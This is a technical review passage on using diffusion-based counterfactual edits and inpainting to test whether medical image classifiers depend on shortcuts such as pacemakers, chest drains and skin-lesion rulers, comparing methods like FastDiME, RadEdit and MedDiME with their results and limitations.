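Weng and colleagues developed FastDiME to test whether a disease classifier relies on a known shortcut, such as a pacemaker. A separate classifier that detects the shortcut guides an edit that removes or adds the device, and the disease classifier then scores the edited image. Because the disease classifier's gradient never guides the edit, a large change in its output is unlikely to be adversarial. A small change is harder to interpret, since the edit may have changed the shortcut classifier's prediction without fully removing the device.

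For each of four datasets, they trained disease classifiers on three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples contained the shortcut. They then flipped the shortcut in every image of a balanced test set. With $f(x)$ for the disease classifier's confidence, $x_i$ for an original image and $x'_i$ for its edited version, they measured the average absolute change

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert f(x_i)-f(x'_i)\rvert$$

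and the average signed change. In the table, a negative signed change means that confidence fell after the edit. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, and the ruler markings are on photographs of skin lesions. CelebA served as a non-medical comparison.

| Label and shortcut | Positives with shortcut (%) | AUROC, same bias | AUROC, balanced | Absolute change | After removal | After addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
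| Cardiomegaly, pacemaker (CheXpert) | 100 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.40 | +0.26 |
| | 50 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Pneumothorax, chest drain (NIH) | 100 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| | 50 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler (ISIC) | 100 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| | 50 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Age, smile (CelebA) | 100 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 | −0.36 | +0.27 |
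| | 50 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.04 |

The absolute change increased with the bias in all four datasets, and the 75% training sets gave values in between. The result was clearest for pacemakers, where the most biased classifier had an AUROC of 0.98 on test images with the same bias but 0.58 on balanced ones. Removing the pacemaker lowered that classifier's confidence by 0.40.

The output of the classifier without the bias also changed, by an average absolute value of 0.12, although the increases and decreases almost cancelled out. Side effects of the edit therefore probably account for part of the 0.36 for the most biased classifier. But every classifier received the same edited images, so the edit alone cannot explain why their responses differed.

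Adding a chest drain raised the most biased disease classifier's confidence by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The removals may have left enough of the drain visible to keep the classifier's confidence from falling further. In a separate test on images that contained the shortcut, FastDiME changed the shortcut classifier's confidence by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains.

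The edit could also alter the disease, since both the generator and the shortcut classifier may have learned that disease and device occur together. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the medical shortcut classifiers only on images of diseased patients, so that signs of disease would not help predict the device. They acknowledge that the generator may still reproduce the correlation.

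### Pacemaker removal as a benchmark

Two later image-editing methods were tested on pacemaker removal, but without a disease classifier. In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe on CheXpert images 512 pixels wide and reran the earlier methods on the same images with the same pacemaker classifier.

| Method | FID | Average pixel change | S³ | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 51.7 | 0.088 | 0.902 | 97.7 |
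| FastDiME | 29.2 | 0.058 | 0.927 | 100.0 |
| MaskDiME | 22.0 | 0.053 | 0.935 | 100.0 |
| FiRe | 17.4 | 0.049 | 0.951 | 100.0 |

A month later, *MedDiME* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presented a method that makes the whole edit in latent space, and reported that it was over 40 times faster than DiME. It changed the pacemaker classifier's confidence by 0.961 on average, almost the same as FiRe's 0.960. For ruler markings on skin images, it had an FID of 28.5 and a flip rate of 91.8%, compared with 34.2 and 91.0% for MaskDiME. It also flipped the prediction between melanoma and an ordinary mole more often than MaskDiME (96.6% against 93.4%), but it changed the pixels more.

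MedDiME's classifier takes latents as input, so the edits explain that classifier rather than an ordinary one that takes X-ray pixels. Zeng and colleagues tested only the removal of pacemakers because current diffusion models struggle to draw realistic ones. FastDiME's result for added pacemakers should therefore be treated with caution, since the disease classifier may have responded to unrealistic pacemakers.

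These experiments amount to a single narrow test because they use the same device, dataset and direction of change. They also report the same scores for the older methods, and the two papers share some authors. The flip rate is measured with the same kind of classifier that guided the edit, so a rate of 100% does not prove that a radiologist would find no pacemaker, or show whether any diagnosis depended on one. Zeng and colleagues write that FiRe's result does not establish broad medical generalisation.

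A classifier that did not guide the edits can give a stricter check. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) added or removed support devices in another set of chest X-rays, and such a classifier found the intended result in 72.9% of cases. The method and data were different, so the figure is not direct evidence about FiRe or MedDiME, but both could be tested in the same way.

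### Shortcuts without a bounded place

Weng and colleagues justify their masks by saying that shortcuts "tend to be highly localized". This is true of a ruler beside a mole, but less so of a pacemaker, whose wires run from a unit near the collarbone to the heart, or a chest drain, which appears as two thin parallel lines that can cross much of the lung.

These devices can also overlap with the evidence for the disease. Pacemaker wires end at the heart, whose size determines whether the patient has cardiomegaly, and a drain lies in the same space as the air of a pneumothorax. Removing the device may therefore mean repainting areas that the diagnosis depends on, even if the mask is drawn perfectly.

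Other shortcuts have no region to mask. Exposure affects the whole image, and scanners and hospitals differ in resolution, contrast and how patients are positioned. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* also cites evidence that networks represent noise spread across an image in earlier layers and a local mark in later ones. If so, methods that build a mask from late feature maps, such as Grad-CAM, may be especially likely to miss diffuse shortcuts.

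Xing and colleagues studied a shortcut that affects the whole image, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Patients with severe pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, are often too ill to stand, so hospitals are more likely to X-ray them lying down and from the front. A classifier can therefore use the view as a sign of effusion. The researchers trained ten classifiers with increasing bias and changed the view of each test image using a generator that can alter the whole image. The share of effusion predictions that changed rose from 11% for the unbiased classifier to 47% for the most biased one. AUROC on the real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 and did not reveal the problem.

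A whole-image edit can also change the signs of disease, because no mask protects them. When Xing and colleagues tested their generator separately, a classifier recovered the original effusion status from only 72.6% of the images with a changed view. Some of these errors may come from the classifier, but the edit probably also altered the effusion in some images. The 11% rate without bias is therefore a better baseline than zero.

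### RadEdit: keeping the shortcut and removing the disease

A mask can still help test a diffuse shortcut if it keeps the shortcut fixed while the disease changes. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses one mask for the area that a text prompt should change, $M_{\text{edit}}$, and another for the area that must stay the same, $M_{\text{keep}}$. Pixels outside both masks can change so that the edit blends in.

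At each denoising step, the diffusion model predicts the noise both with the prompt, $\epsilon_c$, and without it, $\epsilon_\varnothing$. RadEdit applies the prompt only inside the editing mask and then restores the protected area:

$$\begin{aligned}
\hat\epsilon_t &= \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,M_{\text{edit}}\odot(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)\\
x_{t-1} &\leftarrow M_{\text{keep}}\odot x^*_{t-1} + (\mathbf{1}-M_{\text{keep}})\odot x_{t-1}
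\end{aligned}$$

Here $x^*_{t-1}$ is a noisy version of the original and $w=15$ sets the strength of the prompt. RadEdit works in latent space, so it preserves the protected area only approximately.

Pérez-García and colleagues show why they needed both masks. When they used LANCE, an editor without masks, to remove a pneumothorax, it also removed the chest drain and reduced the contrast. In COVID-19 images, it erased or altered the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DiffEdit, which uses a single automatic mask, often missed part of the pneumothorax and included the drain in the mask. Its masks had an overlap score of only 18.4 out of 100 with those drawn by experts. Even with a hand-drawn mask, DiffEdit could leave visible edges.

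RadEdit removed signs of disease from the images and kept the suspected shortcut. It tested two COVID-19 classifiers. One was trained on positive and negative images from different hospitals, so it could use any difference between the two sources, and the other was trained on positives and negatives from the same source. For pneumothorax, RadEdit compared a classifier trained on images in which drains almost always accompanied the disease with one that had also learned to outline the pneumothorax and the drain.

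| Classifier | Accuracy on real images (%) | Accuracy on edited images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, different sources | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, same source | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax, biased by drains | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline drains | 93.7 | 81.7 |

All the edited images should count as healthy, so an accuracy of 5.5% means the classifier still predicted COVID-19 for 94.5% of them. The less biased classifiers did much better on the same images, which is good evidence that the edits had removed most signs of the disease. No classifier guided the edits, so they could not exploit a weakness in the classifier being tested.

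The COVID-19 test left everything outside the marked signs of disease unchanged, including contrast, field of view and side markers, so it could detect reliance on a diffuse difference between hospitals without changing that difference. However, it cannot identify which of the unchanged features the classifier used. Someone must also mark the disease, and Pérez-García and colleagues assume that the disease and the shortcut mostly do not overlap.

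An area can be kept fixed without a sophisticated generator. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) compared a method that applies a learned mask during denoising and also blends the finished edit with the original against a control that only does the blending. The full method met all their criteria for 93.5% of requests, 1.7 percentage points more than the control. Blending in the original lowered the full method's average error in protected areas from 0.0190 to 0.0075.

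### Filling in lesions without a classifier

Inpainting can also remove disease from an image without a prompt or a classifier. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, trained a diffusion model only on healthy mammograms. They used RePaint to fill the box radiologists had drawn around each lesion. No classifier has to change its prediction, so the result is not a counterfactual in the sense used for RCSB or ACE.

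Garcia and colleagues added 1,410 of the edited images to the training data as healthy examples, which increased that class by 13%, and retrained four classifiers. Recall is the share of abnormal images that a classifier detects, and specificity is the share of healthy images that it labels as healthy.

| Classifier | Recall (%) | Specificity (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 63.5 → 68.1 | 82.6 → 78.2 | 80.3 → 80.2 |
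| ViT | 63.1 → 63.7 | 81.6 → 81.7 | 77.8 → 78.4 |
| Mammo-CLIP | 69.0 → 70.7 | 85.2 → 83.8 | 84.6 → 84.8 |
| FPN-MIL | 73.1 → 75.0 | 80.2 → 78.6 | 84.1 → 84.0 |

Recall rose for all four classifiers, but specificity fell for three and AUROC hardly changed. The classifiers mostly became more likely to label an image abnormal, and only slightly better at distinguishing the classes. With specificity fixed at 80%, recall still rose by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Part of the shift toward abnormal predictions may come from the training weights. Garcia and colleagues recalculated these after adding the healthy images, which gave each abnormal image more weight.

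The edited images could also introduce a new shortcut. Garcia and colleagues shrank the mammograms for inpainting and then enlarged them, which may have left the whole image slightly blurred. Since every edited image had the label "healthy", a classifier could learn to associate blur with that label.

The inpainting was fairly convincing. In a blind test, an experienced radiologist rated 70 edited mammograms only slightly below 30 real ones, although in a wider review the inpainting tended to look less realistic for larger lesions. The FID was 10.1 for whole images but 37.7 for crops of the filled boxes. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap is consistent with copied pixels improving the whole-image score despite flaws in the new content.

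The retraining results do not show what a classifier relied on. To test that, one would compare its predictions for each original image and its edited version. If it still classified the image as abnormal after the lesion was removed, it might be relying on something outside the box or responding to a trace of the inpainting. Garcia and colleagues chose not to make this comparison because they think it has limited value for interpreting a classifier. RadEdit's results suggest that the comparison can be informative when a less biased classifier serves as a control.

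### Counterfactuals without a generator

In RadEdit's comparison with LANCE, the drain disappeared along with the pneumothorax because the diffusion model had learned that they occur together, regardless of what the disease classifier had learned. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) warn more generally that a counterfactual may reflect the generator's assumptions as well as the classifier's decision boundary, and that a realistic image can obscure the evidence behind a prediction.

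Their method therefore uses no generator. It first analyses images that the classifier calls diseased, covering different combinations of regions to find a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve the prediction. One variant also requires that covering these pixels changes the prediction. To explain a "healthy" image, the method then

1. finds the most similar diseased image,
2. takes the pixel values from that image's causally responsible region,
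3. moves the values inside a small rectangle of the healthy image towards them, and
4. enlarges the rectangle if the prediction does not flip.

A user can choose where the rectangle goes. On 560 brain scans, the variant with the stricter requirement flipped 85% of predictions within a perceptual distance of 0.25 from the original. On 277 skin images, it flipped 67% within a distance of 0.48. It did better than a diffusion method and an older generative method when only small changes counted, but both of those methods flipped predictions on more of the skin images when larger changes were allowed.

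Because the method has no generator, it avoids a generator's assumptions but also loses its protection against adversarial edits. It sorts the borrowed pixel values and discards their arrangement, so it transfers the brightness or colour of a tumour but not its shape. Covering parts of the scan to find the responsible pixels also creates images unlike those the classifier was trained on, which is the problem that led Chang and colleagues to use inpainting.

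Kelly and colleagues argue that an edit need not look like disease to be useful, because someone checking a classifier wants to know whether a small, harmless change can produce a diagnosis. This is a good reason to report such changes in diagnosis. But the scans contained no known shortcut, and the success measure counts any edit within a set distance that changes the prediction, so it would also accept an ordinary adversarial example. The results therefore show that the classifiers are sensitive to these edits, but not that they rely on the same cues in unedited scans.
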